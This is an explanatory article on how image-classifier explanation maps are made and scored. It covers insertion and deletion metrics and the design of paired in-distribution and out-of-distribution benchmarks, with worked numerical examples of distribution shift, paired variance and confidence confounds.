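# Paired in-distribution and out-of-distribution image benchmarks for testing explanations

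## How image explanations are made and scored

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which contain millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled examples. People cannot tell from those numbers why the network made a decision, so explanation methods try to mark the parts of a picture that led to it. Researchers test whether the marks are right partly with paired benchmarks. Each benchmark pairs images like those the classifier learned from with a set that differs in some way, such as noisier copies of the same photographs.

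The network computes a raw value, called the logit, for each class on its list. A logit can be any real number. Usually a final step called the softmax then maps the logits to values between 0 and 1 (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*). The softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the final values add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each value is the classifier's confidence in that class relative to the other classes on the list. If a classifier of 200 bird species is given a picture of a teapot, its confidences for those species still add up to 1.

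An attribution map is a grid the size of the picture that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to the prediction. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the photograph, and many papers call it a saliency map. Each map belongs to one model, one picture and one class. In a photograph with a dog and a cat, the maps for "cat" and "dog" should each highlight the matching animal. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes a map that explains an error. ResNet-50, a widely used network, mistakenly identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

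### Four ways to make a map

Grad-CAM works from inside the network. A convolutional network passes the picture through layers of small filters, and each filter leaves behind a feature map, a coarse grid of where its pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer and compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell, which is to say how much the logit would move if that cell's value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives that map one weight. The method then adds up the feature maps, each times its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

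$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the k-th feature map, $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight for class c, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, because negative cells probably belong to other classes. In the networks of the time, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which the method stretches over the whole picture. This grid can locate the cat but is too coarse to show that its stripes mattered.

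Integrated Gradients works at the level of the pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built it around two requirements: if changing a single feature changes the prediction, that feature must get a nonzero score, and two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same map. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and fades in the real picture $x$ step by step, taking the gradient of the output $f$ for each pixel along the way:

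$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps comes within 5% of the integral, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. If confidence is 0.90 on the photograph and 0.10 on a black baseline, the pixel scores add up to 0.80. The baseline is a weakness of the method because any pixel that matches it makes the first factor in the formula zero, and so scores exactly zero. With a black baseline, the pure black feathers of a coot score zero no matter how much the network used them.

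LIME explains a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, introduced it for classifiers of any kind. For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It makes many copies of the picture with random sets of superpixels greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each superpixel's weight in the linear model becomes its score on the map. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. Fifty superpixels can be greyed out in about a million billion combinations, so the linear model has to estimate the classifier's output for nearly all of them.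 The scores also depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall, which researchers are still studying. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of dividing scanned pages.

Subset selection ranks image regions, then turns the ranking into a map. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing saliency map to group square patches into regions. A later paper with the same main title (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) needs no such map and divides the image into 49 superpixels. Its method, LiMA, builds on a greedy search, which tries every region alone, keeps the best, then tries each of the other 48 alongside it, and continues until all are ranked. A full greedy ranking takes 1,225 trials, but LiMA needs only 805 because it also picks out the least useful regions as it goes. The best region at each step is the one that gives the highest weighted sum of four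 scores. Two scores have nearly all the weight. One measures how closely the features of the chosen regions resemble the target class, and the other measures how much of that resemblance the rest of the image loses without them. The remaining two reward a confident classifier and a varied choice of regions. To make the map, LiMA gives the first region a fixed value and each later region the previous region's value minus the size of the change the later region made to the two main scores.

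The 2024 paper offered a proof that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value under two conditions. The objective must be submodular, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already shown, and it must never fall when a region is added. LiMA no longer makes these assumptions. A beak and an eye together may add more than the sum of what each adds alone, and a patch of background may lower the score. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) makes a similar concession about practical networks. The ranking therefore has no theoretical guarantee, and the evidence for it comes from tests.

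### What counts as a good explanation

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water, because nearly every waterbird in its training photographs was swimming. Given a photograph of a duck on a pond, the classifier predicts "waterbird", and the explanation map highlights the pond. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person would point to. This map is faithful but implausible, because the classifier used the water and a person would point to the duck. A map that highlighted the duck would be more plausible, but it would misrepresent what the classifier used.

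Stability is a separate property that measures how little an explanation changes between two versions of an input, such as the duck photograph before and after a slight darkening. High stability is easy to achieve. A method that always marked the middle of the picture would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a real case similar to the invented waterbird example. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine images for each. It scored well on further images from the same search engine but only 82% on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and when the researchers checked the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test.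 The maps were useful because they highlighted features that don't plausibly explain who is a doctor. The improvement after this change is also some indirect evidence that the maps were faithful.

Conversely, a plausible map can be unfaithful to the model. Chen, Liang and colleagues show a photograph of a clownfish on which a rival method, HSIC-Attribution, drew a map that picked out the fish fairly neatly. When they revealed regions of the picture to the model in the order that map ranked them, the model did not respond to the fish. LiMA's map also included some of the surrounding background, and the model recognised the class when those regions were visible. This is a single picture chosen by LiMA's inventors, so it doesn't show how often plausible maps are unfaithful.

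Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, because people can mark the region a map should highlight. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation*, collected eight datasets with such human markings. One of their measures is intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the marking divided by the total area they cover together. Another is the pointing game, which counts how often the map's highest point lands inside the marking. The map of the pond would score poorly on both. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this kind of scoring can penalise a correct map. For example, if a classifier used the road to identify a car, a correct map would highlight the road and score poorly against a box around the car.

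Faithfulness has no such ground truth because, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, nobody knows the true contributions. Researchers instead change the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. In an early test of this kind, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time and checked whether the patches that changed the network's score were also the ones Grad-CAM had marked. The rank correlation was 0.254, which is not high but is above the 0.168 to 0.220 of earlier methods. Many other tests have followed. Klein, Lüth and colleagues use eleven for faithfulness alone in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), including the insertion and deletion scores.

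### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the insertion and deletion scores. Insertion starts from a blanked or blurred version of the picture and reveals its regions, most important first according to the map, recording the classifier's confidence in the class after each step. The insertion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of the picture shown, from 0 to 1. If the map ranks the right regions first, confidence rises early and the area is large, so a higher score is better. Deletion starts from the full picture and removes regions in the same order. Confidence should then drop sharply early on, so a lower score is better.

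Take a picture cut into four equal regions, which a map has ranked from first to fourth. The classifier responds like this:

| Regions revealed or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence while inserting | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Confidence while deleting | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The trapezoid rule gives the area under each curve. Each strip between neighbouring points is one quarter wide, and its height is the average of the two confidences. For insertion, the four averages are 0.35, 0.70, 0.825 and 0.875. They add up to 2.75, and a quarter of that gives a score of 0.6875. For deletion, the averages are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1.20 and give a score of 0.30.

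Reversing the ranking shows how a bad map would score. If both tests use the same blank canvas, revealing the fourth region first, then the third, and so on produces the same images as the original deletion run, in reverse order. The insertion score falls to 0.30 and the deletion score rises to 0.6875. Both scores depend only on the order of the regions, so doubling every value on the map would change neither.

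The choice of background affects the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that revealing a region on a plain background can introduce misleading evidence. An oval region, for example, may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. They therefore insert pixels onto a blurred copy of the picture, which raises the scores of all methods. For deletion they set pixels to zero, because a good network can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. LiMA's evaluation uses zero for both. Papers also calculate the scores differently. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) averages the confidence after each step and leaves out the starting point. In the four-region example, this would give insertion and deletion scores of 0.7875 and 0.20 instead of 0.6875 and 0.30, but the difference almost disappears with hundreds of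 steps. Gevaert and colleagues stop deleting once 15% of the pixels are gone, and they track the logit instead of the confidence.

So a score means something beside other scores from the same set-up, and not much on its own. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Petsiuk and colleagues reported these results:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
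|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.6766 | 0.1232 |
| LIME | 0.6940 | 0.1217 |
| RISE | 0.7267 | 0.1076 |

RISE is their own method, which averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the network's confidence in the class when that mask is applied. In the LiMA paper, RISE gets an insertion score of only 0.4920, on a larger network, a different selection of ImageNet pictures and an all-zero canvas. LiMA gets 0.6538 there, with a deletion score of 0.0567 against 0.1101 for RISE. This lead is large, but part of it arises because LiMA picks regions by how well they bring out the class when revealed and how poorly the network recognises the class without them, which is nearly what the two scores measure.

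All of these numbers come from images like those the classifier was trained on. In use, it will also be given grainier photographs, photographs from other collections, and birds of species it wasn't trained to recognize. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that subset-selection explanations get markedly worse on them. Someone who gets an answer and a map for such an image therefore needs to know whether the map is still reliable.

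## Kinds of counterpart and what each pairing holds fixed

The correct response to an out-of-distribution image depends on how it differs from the training data. A bird classifier should still answer "duck" for a grainy copy of a duck photograph or a duck from a different dataset, but none of its classes fits a teapot. Averaging explanation scores over all three would mix cases in which a good explanation map should behave differently, so a benchmark has to specify which kind of difference it tests.

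### Why "a difference in distribution" is too broad

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the standard definition. Test data are in-distribution when P(X, Y), the probability of drawing picture X with label Y, is the same as in training, and out-of-distribution when it is not. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this kind of definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general.

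Under the definition, even a very small shift makes a test set OOD. Suppose the training photographs are half ducks and half gulls, and the same photographers later supply test photographs from a lake where 51% of the birds are ducks. The test set is OOD because P(X, Y) has changed, although no photograph in it is unusual. A set of random-noise images is also OOD, and a method could handle the lake photographs perfectly but fail completely on the noise.

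"In-distribution" (ID) is hardly better defined, because researchers have only the training images, not the distribution itself. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) cites a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that, in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has, new test images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Strictly, only the training images are unambiguously ID, so anyone who builds an OOD test set has to make subjective choices. The paper describes one attempt to limit this subjectivity, in which two people independently labelled candidate images for ImageNet and the test set kept only those that both had marked as OOD. The resulting set is cleaner but leaves out borderline images, which may be the ones a deployed classifier receives most often.

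Low probability under the training distribution cannot define OOD, because even in one dimension, OOD data can be more probable than the training data. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Under the training distribution, the average log-density is −½ log(2π) − ½, or about −1.42, for the training data and −½ log(2π) − 0.005, or about −0.92, for the OOD data. The OOD average is higher because the OOD points cluster near 0, where the training density is highest. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that models that estimate the density of whole images can also rank OOD images wrongly, because they are sensitive to low-level statistics.

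Other definitions start from what the classifier is for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) begins with the operational design domain, the declared conditions under which a system is meant to work. It distinguishes inputs outside those conditions from inputs inside them that the developers collected too few examples of or the model learned badly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, holds that for most tasks "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels, so an OOD image shows no class from the training data. Under that rule, the grainy duck is not OOD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that some researchers reserve the term for new classes, while others also include changes of style, context or domain.

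### Transformed, related, complement and synthetic

Farquhar and Gal divide OOD data into four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. In image benchmarks the four look like this.

Applying a known operation t to each ID image x produces a transformed counterpart t(x), which inherits the label of x. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) used four operations (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness), each at the highest of five intensities. The inherited label is right only while the object stays recognisable. With enough noise on an image of a duck, even a person could not name the animal, and the label "duck" would then describe only the original image.

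A related counterpart is a dataset from a different source that serves the same task or a similar one. For a classifier for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, Gupta and colleagues use the North American Birds dataset as the related counterpart. No operation turns one collection into the other. They may differ in photographers, cameras, seasons, habitats and how the pictures were selected, and usually nobody has a full list of the differences.

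A complement counterpart shows things that the training data do not cover, such as an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that nobody can expect the classifier to recognise the aeroplane as foreign, because it has learned only from cats and dogs. The size of the complement depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. For a classifier of 200 bird species, it could be the species missing from the list or everything that is not a bird, and these make very different tests.

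Synthetic counterparts are computer-generated. *Expecting The Unexpected* includes one set from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, with 25 pictures per class, and another from text-to-image models. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) uses "synthetic" differently, for data that researchers sample from a causal graph they designed. The graph has an environment variable with arrows to the inputs and the labels, so the researchers know which relationship changes when the environment does. In both senses, "synthetic" describes how the data were made, whereas the other three names describe how the data relate to the training set, so the categories overlap. For example, a generated picture can also be related if it shows a mallard, or complement if it shows a bird that does not exist.

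*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a radar study, uses several types of counterpart. It pairs a ten-class set of measured radar images of targets with simulated versions of them. Its classifiers are trained on the simulated images and tested on the measured ones, so the simulated images are ID and the measured ones are the counterpart. Radar images from a higher elevation, in which the targets have shorter shadows, are a related counterpart. The study also includes 7,200 greyscale photographs of objects and 7,200 images of random noise. Whether any of these images is OOD depends on the training data, so the simulated images would be the counterpart for a classifier trained on the measured ones.

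Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for stating the scope of the shift being considered. The phrase "tested on OOD data" is too vague for a paired image benchmark. The cases above suggest that a useful statement would cover which images the model learned from (including any general collection used for pretraining), the type of counterpart, whether the two sides share classes, and what else is known to differ between them.

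### Covariate shift, semantic shift and distance

Much of the literature instead classifies shifts by whether the relation between pictures and labels changes. Tamang and colleagues call a shift covariate when P(X), the distribution of pictures, changes but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the picture, does not. In their example, the training photographs show dogs in front of grass, and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat in front of a dark background, but the correct label is still "dog". They call a shift semantic when P(Y | X) changes. A fox may look much like a dog, but a classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label for it.

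Noise, blur and other transformations are covariate shifts as long as the object stays recognisable, and a complement counterpart is a semantic shift. Related counterparts are harder to classify. Suppose two birdwatching communities photograph the same species, but one labels hybrid ducks as the more common parent species and the other labels them as the rarer one. The same photograph would then get different labels in the two collections, so P(Y | X) would differ even though both collections contain the same classes.

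The correct label can stay the same while the evidence for it changes, so tests of explanations need to distinguish two kinds of shift. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) does this for classifiers that first score a picture on a list of concepts and then predict a class from those scores. A low-level shift, such as added noise, blur or pixelization, leaves the distribution of concept scores unchanged. A concept-level shift changes the concept scores but not the distribution of predictions. Black-headed gulls are an example of a concept-level shift. They lose their dark hoods in winter, so a classifier that relied on the hood in summer may have to rely on the bill. If it still answers correctly, a faithful map should move from the head to the bill, and a benchmark that treats every change in the map as a fault would wrongly penalize this change.

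Researchers also call OOD collections "near" or "far". The usual example starts from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and birds. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of the same sort of picture, is near, and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, is far. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) object that these labels only reflect how hard the task is for a detector, since nobody had a measure of nearness that did not depend on a model. They replace the single distance with two kinds of similarity to the training images, visual similarity and semantic similarity, which means that the pictures show the same sort of thing.

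| | Semantically similar | Semantically different |
|---|---|---|
| **Visually similar** | in-distribution | near OOD |
| **Visually different** | shifted | far OOD |

In this scheme, a photo of a sparrow that the model hasn't learned to classify, on a familiar kind of branch, is near OOD, and a photo of a house number is far OOD. A photo of a duck with added noise is shifted, provided the noise is visible.

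To use the scheme, Mukhoti and colleagues need to measure both similarities. For the visual one they pass two pictures through a trained network and add up the squared differences between the features in its layers, a measure known as LPIPS. For the semantic one they run a picture through an ensemble of T separately trained classifiers and calculate how much the classifiers disagree:

$$I \approx H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

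$p_t$ is the list of class confidences from classifier t, and H is entropy, which is zero when all the confidence is on one class and largest when it is spread evenly. If one classifier gives 100% to robin and another gives 100% to wren, their average is 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69. Each classifier alone has an entropy of zero, so I is 0.69. If both classifiers instead give 50% to each species, the two terms are equal and I is zero. The measure therefore increases with disagreement between classifiers, but not with uncertainty they share. For near OOD images on ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues used three classifiers and kept generated images with values between 0.4 and 0.8.

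Disagreement between classifiers is a usable but imperfect stand-in for a difference in meaning. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, want a classifier that knows only lions and tigers to give each class 50% when shown a liger, a cross between the two. If every classifier in the ensemble did so, the disagreement score I would be zero and the liger would count as semantically similar to the training data. The same would happen if they all confidently made the same mistake. The semantic axis therefore still depends on models, though it uses a group of them and a stated rule.

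Even if distance were measured more carefully, the type of shift would still need to be named, because different types can get similar scores. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors, programs that score how foreign each image is, on models trained on CIFAR-10. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. AUROC was high for many kinds of counterpart, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used the score to identify the kind of OOD image. They also prove that, under mild conditions, for any single score there are two other distributions, different from each other and from the training distribution, that produce the same spread of scores as the training distribution.

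### A semantic shift for a stated task

Ahmed and Courville think that many of the common pairs test the wrong thing. Researchers train on CIFAR-10, whose pictures each have an object in the foreground, and then use random noise, house numbers or scenes as the OOD data. Low-level statistics are enough to tell these apart, and they report that very trivial methods do reasonably well on such benchmarks. Even when the OOD pictures also show objects, the dataset has quirks from how its makers gathered and selected them, and a detector may have learned to recognise only those quirks.

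Their alternative is to state the task first and ask which differences matter for it. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a scene classifier. For an object classifier, the bed is still an ordinary bed, and lower confidence because of the kitchen would show a bias. Differences in camera or image compression are irrelevant to most tasks, and the classifier should cope with them. On this view, a detector should raise an alarm only when the shift is semantic for the stated task. One of their examples is iNaturalist, a website where people upload wildlife photographs for identification. When a photograph shows a species new to the system, the system should request expert help instead of confidently giving a wrong name.

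A harder case is a species that the model was trained on, photographed by another community. Suppose the classifier learned cardinals from CUB and is now given a cardinal from the North American Birds dataset. The photograph is OOD under the standard definition, because it comes from a different distribution, but not under the label rule in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Farquhar and Gal's scheme classifies it as related data. Mukhoti and colleagues' table classifies it as shifted if it looks different enough from the CUB photographs, and as in-distribution otherwise. Ahmed and Courville would not count it as an anomaly, because the bird is still a cardinal and the classifier's job is to name the species.

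Their answer is convincing for a warning system, since an alarm for every photograph from a new phone would be useless. *Expecting The Unexpected* takes a middle position in one of its tests, where a corrupted image counts as something to detect only if the classifier gets it wrong. By that standard, the same cardinal could be worth flagging for a weak classifier but not for a strong one.

For testing explanations, the argument partly reverses. The cardinal from another community is among the most useful images a benchmark can have, because it has a right answer that the classifier should find, and the user will want to know whether the map still marks what the classifier used. A benchmark limited to semantic shifts would leave out many of the unfamiliar photographs that people want classified. The requirement to name the task and sort the images by it still applies. If the second collection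 also contains species that are not in CUB, those photographs are a semantic shift, and averaging their results with those for the cardinals gives a number that describes neither group. The sorting also changes with the task. For example, male cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, a difference that a species classifier should ignore but a sex classifier needs.

For new classes, Ahmed and Courville recommend a design that keeps more of the background constant. The researcher trains as many classifiers as there are classes, leaving a different class out each time, and tests whether each classifier flags images of the class it wasn't trained on. The left-out images come from the same collection as the rest, so selection biases stay much the same. For finer distinctions, they propose subsets of ImageNet, such as one of six kinds of spider with 300 test images, where a classifier is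 trained on five kinds and tested on the sixth. They prefer repeated trials to a single split because any one left-out class might be easy or hard to detect. However, each trial uses a new classifier, and maps from two classifiers may differ for reasons unrelated to the left-out class.

### Pairing by collection, by class and by image

A counterpart of any type can match the original closely or loosely. In the loosest pairing, a researcher compares one whole collection with another. The classifier, the explanation method and its settings should stay the same, but the images can differ in any way. A different mix of classes is enough to change the average score. Suppose that in both collections, maps of ducks have an average insertion score of 0.80 and maps of sparrows 0.40. If ducks make up half of the original collection and a fifth of the counterpart, with sparrows making up the rest, the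 average falls from 0.60 to 0.48 even though the explanations are no worse.

Class-level pairing removes this effect. The researcher compares ducks with ducks and sparrows with sparrows, then averages the two differences, which gives zero in this example. The individual bird, its pose, the background and the camera still vary, and may differ systematically between the two sets of images. For example, one community may photograph its sparrows at garden feeders and the other in hedges, which could make one set harder to classify even though the species match.

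In an image-level pair, both pictures show one scene, so the object, class, pose and viewpoint are the same. A noisy copy of a photograph is the simplest case, and the radar study's simulated versions of measured images come close to it. Only the operation applied to the original should vary, but it is easy to change more than intended. If the researcher saves the noisy copies as compressed files and leaves the originals uncompressed, the comparison tests noise and compression together. Saving both in the same format solves that. The researcher also has to explain the same class in both pictures. Otherwise, if the classifier changes its answer from "duck" to "goose" on the noisy copy, the researcher would be comparing an explanation map for "duck" with one for "goose".

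Some combinations of type and level are routine, and others hardly exist:

| Type of counterpart | Paired by collection | Paired by class | Paired by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | noisy copies against a different set of clean photographs | noisy ducks against other, clean ducks | each photograph against its own noisy copy |
| Related | all of one bird collection against all of another | cardinals from each collection | rare: one bird, one moment, two cameras |
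| Complement | birds against household objects | no shared class; at best an unlearned sparrow against a learned one | one scene with the bird swapped for an unlearned species |
| Synthetic | generated birds against photographs | generated ducks against photographed ducks | a simulated version of each real image |

There is little reason to pair transformed counterparts more loosely than image by image, because every altered image has an original. Related counterparts can usually be paired only by class. Pairing is weakest in the complement row, because a class the model never learned has no in-distribution partner of the same class. Image-level pairs there require editing the image, which has side effects.

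### The paired difference and its variance

With image-level pairs, the natural quantity to report is the average change per image. Let $a_i$ be the explanation score on original image i and $b_i$ the score on its counterpart. Over n pairs, the paired difference is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i)$$

A negative value means that the score fell on the counterparts, and a lower insertion score is worse. For example, four photographs might have insertion scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and their noisy copies 0.15, 0.36, 0.52 and 0.77. The changes are −0.05, −0.04, −0.08 and −0.03, with an average of −0.05. The scores vary widely because some photographs are much easier than others, but the changes are similar in size.

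Subtracting the two collection averages would also give −0.05. What pairing changes is how precisely the researcher knows the answer. Write s₁ for the standard deviation of the original scores, s₂ for that of the counterpart scores, and r for the correlation between the two scores of a pair. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is r·s₁·s₂. Averaging over n independent pairs divides the result by n:

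$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{n}$$

With s₁ = s₂ = 0.2, n = 400 and r = 0.8, the numerator is 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.064, or 0.016. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.006. For two unmatched samples of 400 images each, r is zero and the standard error is about 0.014. If the measured drop is 0.02, the 95% interval for the change (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.032 to −0.008 for the pairs, which is good evidence of a real drop. For the unmatched samples it runs from −0.048 to +0.008, which includes zero. Unmatched samples would need 2,000 images each to be as precise as the 400 pairs.

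Class-level pairing usually falls in between. If half of the variance in each collection comes from differences between classes, and both collections have the same number of images from each class, the standard error in this example is 0.010.

The gain depends on r. A light change to the picture leaves easy photographs easy and hard ones hard, so r is high. Severe noise can scramble that order and lower r. At r = 0.2 the standard error is already back to 0.013, and if r were negative, it would be larger than with unmatched samples. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten photographs from one burst of the same duck contain much less information than photographs of ten different ducks, and five noise levels applied to one photograph do not make five independent pairs. In the second case the researcher can average the five measured changes and count the photograph once.

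None of this identifies what caused the drop. An insertion score is built from the classifier's confidence, and noise tends to lower confidence. In the earlier example with four regions, the insertion score was 0.6875. Suppose that noise cuts the confidence at every step by a tenth and leaves the ranking of the regions unchanged. The score falls by 0.069 to about 0.619, even though the map is identical. If something similar happens in all 400 pairs, the paired difference will be precise and clearly negative, and a reader could easily take it as proof that the explanations got worse. The lower confidence is a confound, a second change that accompanies the one under test. Because it is present in every pair, subtracting the originals' scores does not remove it, and more images would only narrow the interval around the same −0.069.

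## What explanation robustness means and what else moves the scores

Whether a lower score means a worse explanation depends on what a map should do on an unfamiliar image. Some researchers call a map robust if it stays the same under the shift, while others call it robust if it stays faithful, meaning that it still shows what the model used.

### Staying the same or staying faithful

Gupta and colleagues write that when a model predicts "cat", its explanation map should highlight the same features, such as ears and whiskers, even on inputs unlike the model's training data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes four axioms for how explanations should behave under small changes not designed to fool the model. They include stability under small perturbations and what the paper calls distributional robustness.

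*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures faithfulness instead. Its explainer describes a network's internal activity as a combination of learned features. It doesn't produce an attribution map, but whether an explanation stays faithful under shift is also a question for maps. The researchers fitted the explainer on in-distribution data, then gradually rotated and rescaled the input distribution. The explainer became steadily less faithful as the shift grew. Klein and colleagues use one set of metrics for faithfulness and another for robustness, by which they mean stability under small changes.

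The requirements can conflict. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a proof for Shapley values. These divide a model's output among its features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. The scores add up to the output minus a fixed baseline, so if the model gives different outputs for two inputs, at least one score must differ. The same argument works for Integrated Gradients. If noise lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, and its confidence on a black baseline image is 0.10, the pixel scores must add up to 0.80 on the original and 0.50 on the noisy copy.

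Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only the order of the regions, but a correct order can also change. In another example from the same work, a model adds two features, and the shift swaps their ranges. The inputs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) both give an output of 2. With a baseline of zero, each feature's score is its own value, so the order of importance reverses between the two inputs.

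The same can happen with photographs of black-headed gulls, which lose their dark hoods in winter. If the classifier switched from the hood to the bill, a map that stayed on the head would be stable but wrong. When stability and faithfulness conflict, faithfulness should take priority, because the map is meant to show what the model used. Stability is a fair test only with separate evidence that the model used the same regions in both pictures.

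### From a lower score to a worse explanation

Suppose a benchmark finds lower insertion scores on the counterparts than on the originals. The conclusion that the explanations became less faithful needs three premises:

1. Equally faithful maps would get equal scores on the original and the counterpart.
2. Both maps explain the same prediction.
3. The classifier's response to a partly covered picture shows what it used in the whole picture, and does so equally well on both sides.

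Any of these can be false when the explanation method works as well as it did before.

### Lower confidence

Write c(t) for the classifier's confidence when a fraction t of the picture is visible. The insertion score is the area under this curve. If a shift multiplies every confidence by the same factor k and the map stays the same, the score is multiplied by k as well:

$$\int_0^1 k\,c(t)\,dt = k\int_0^1 c(t)\,dt$$

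The deletion score scales in the same way. In the earlier example with four regions, insertion was 0.6875 and deletion was 0.30. Halving every confidence gives 0.344 and 0.15. The same map now looks worse on insertion but better on deletion, where lower is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts deletion from insertion to get a single measure of faithfulness, but this doesn't remove the effect of scaling. In this example, the difference also halves, from 0.388 to 0.194.

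Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, found this pattern in real networks. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which have the same architectures but learned from images altered to mislead them. The adversarially trained networks were less confident. On images that both versions labelled correctly, average confidence was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary networks got better insertion scores and the adversarially trained ones better deletion scores, with every kind of explanation method tested. Two tests against human-drawn boxes showed no significant difference, except for gradient-based methods, where the adversarially trained networks did better. The study compares networks, whereas a paired benchmark compares images on one network, but lower confidence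 affects the scores in the same way.

An obvious remedy is to divide each score by the confidence on the full picture. This works if the shift multiplies every confidence by the same factor, but noise may instead make the classifier less decisive. Suppose the classifier has only two classes and noise halves its logits. A confidence of 0.90 then falls to 0.75, while a confidence of 0.10 rises to 0.25. With the four-region map unchanged, the scores are:

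| | Original | Confidences halved | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full picture | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.688 | 0.344 | 0.605 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
| Insertion divided by full-picture confidence | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.807 |
| Deletion divided by full-picture confidence | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.511 |

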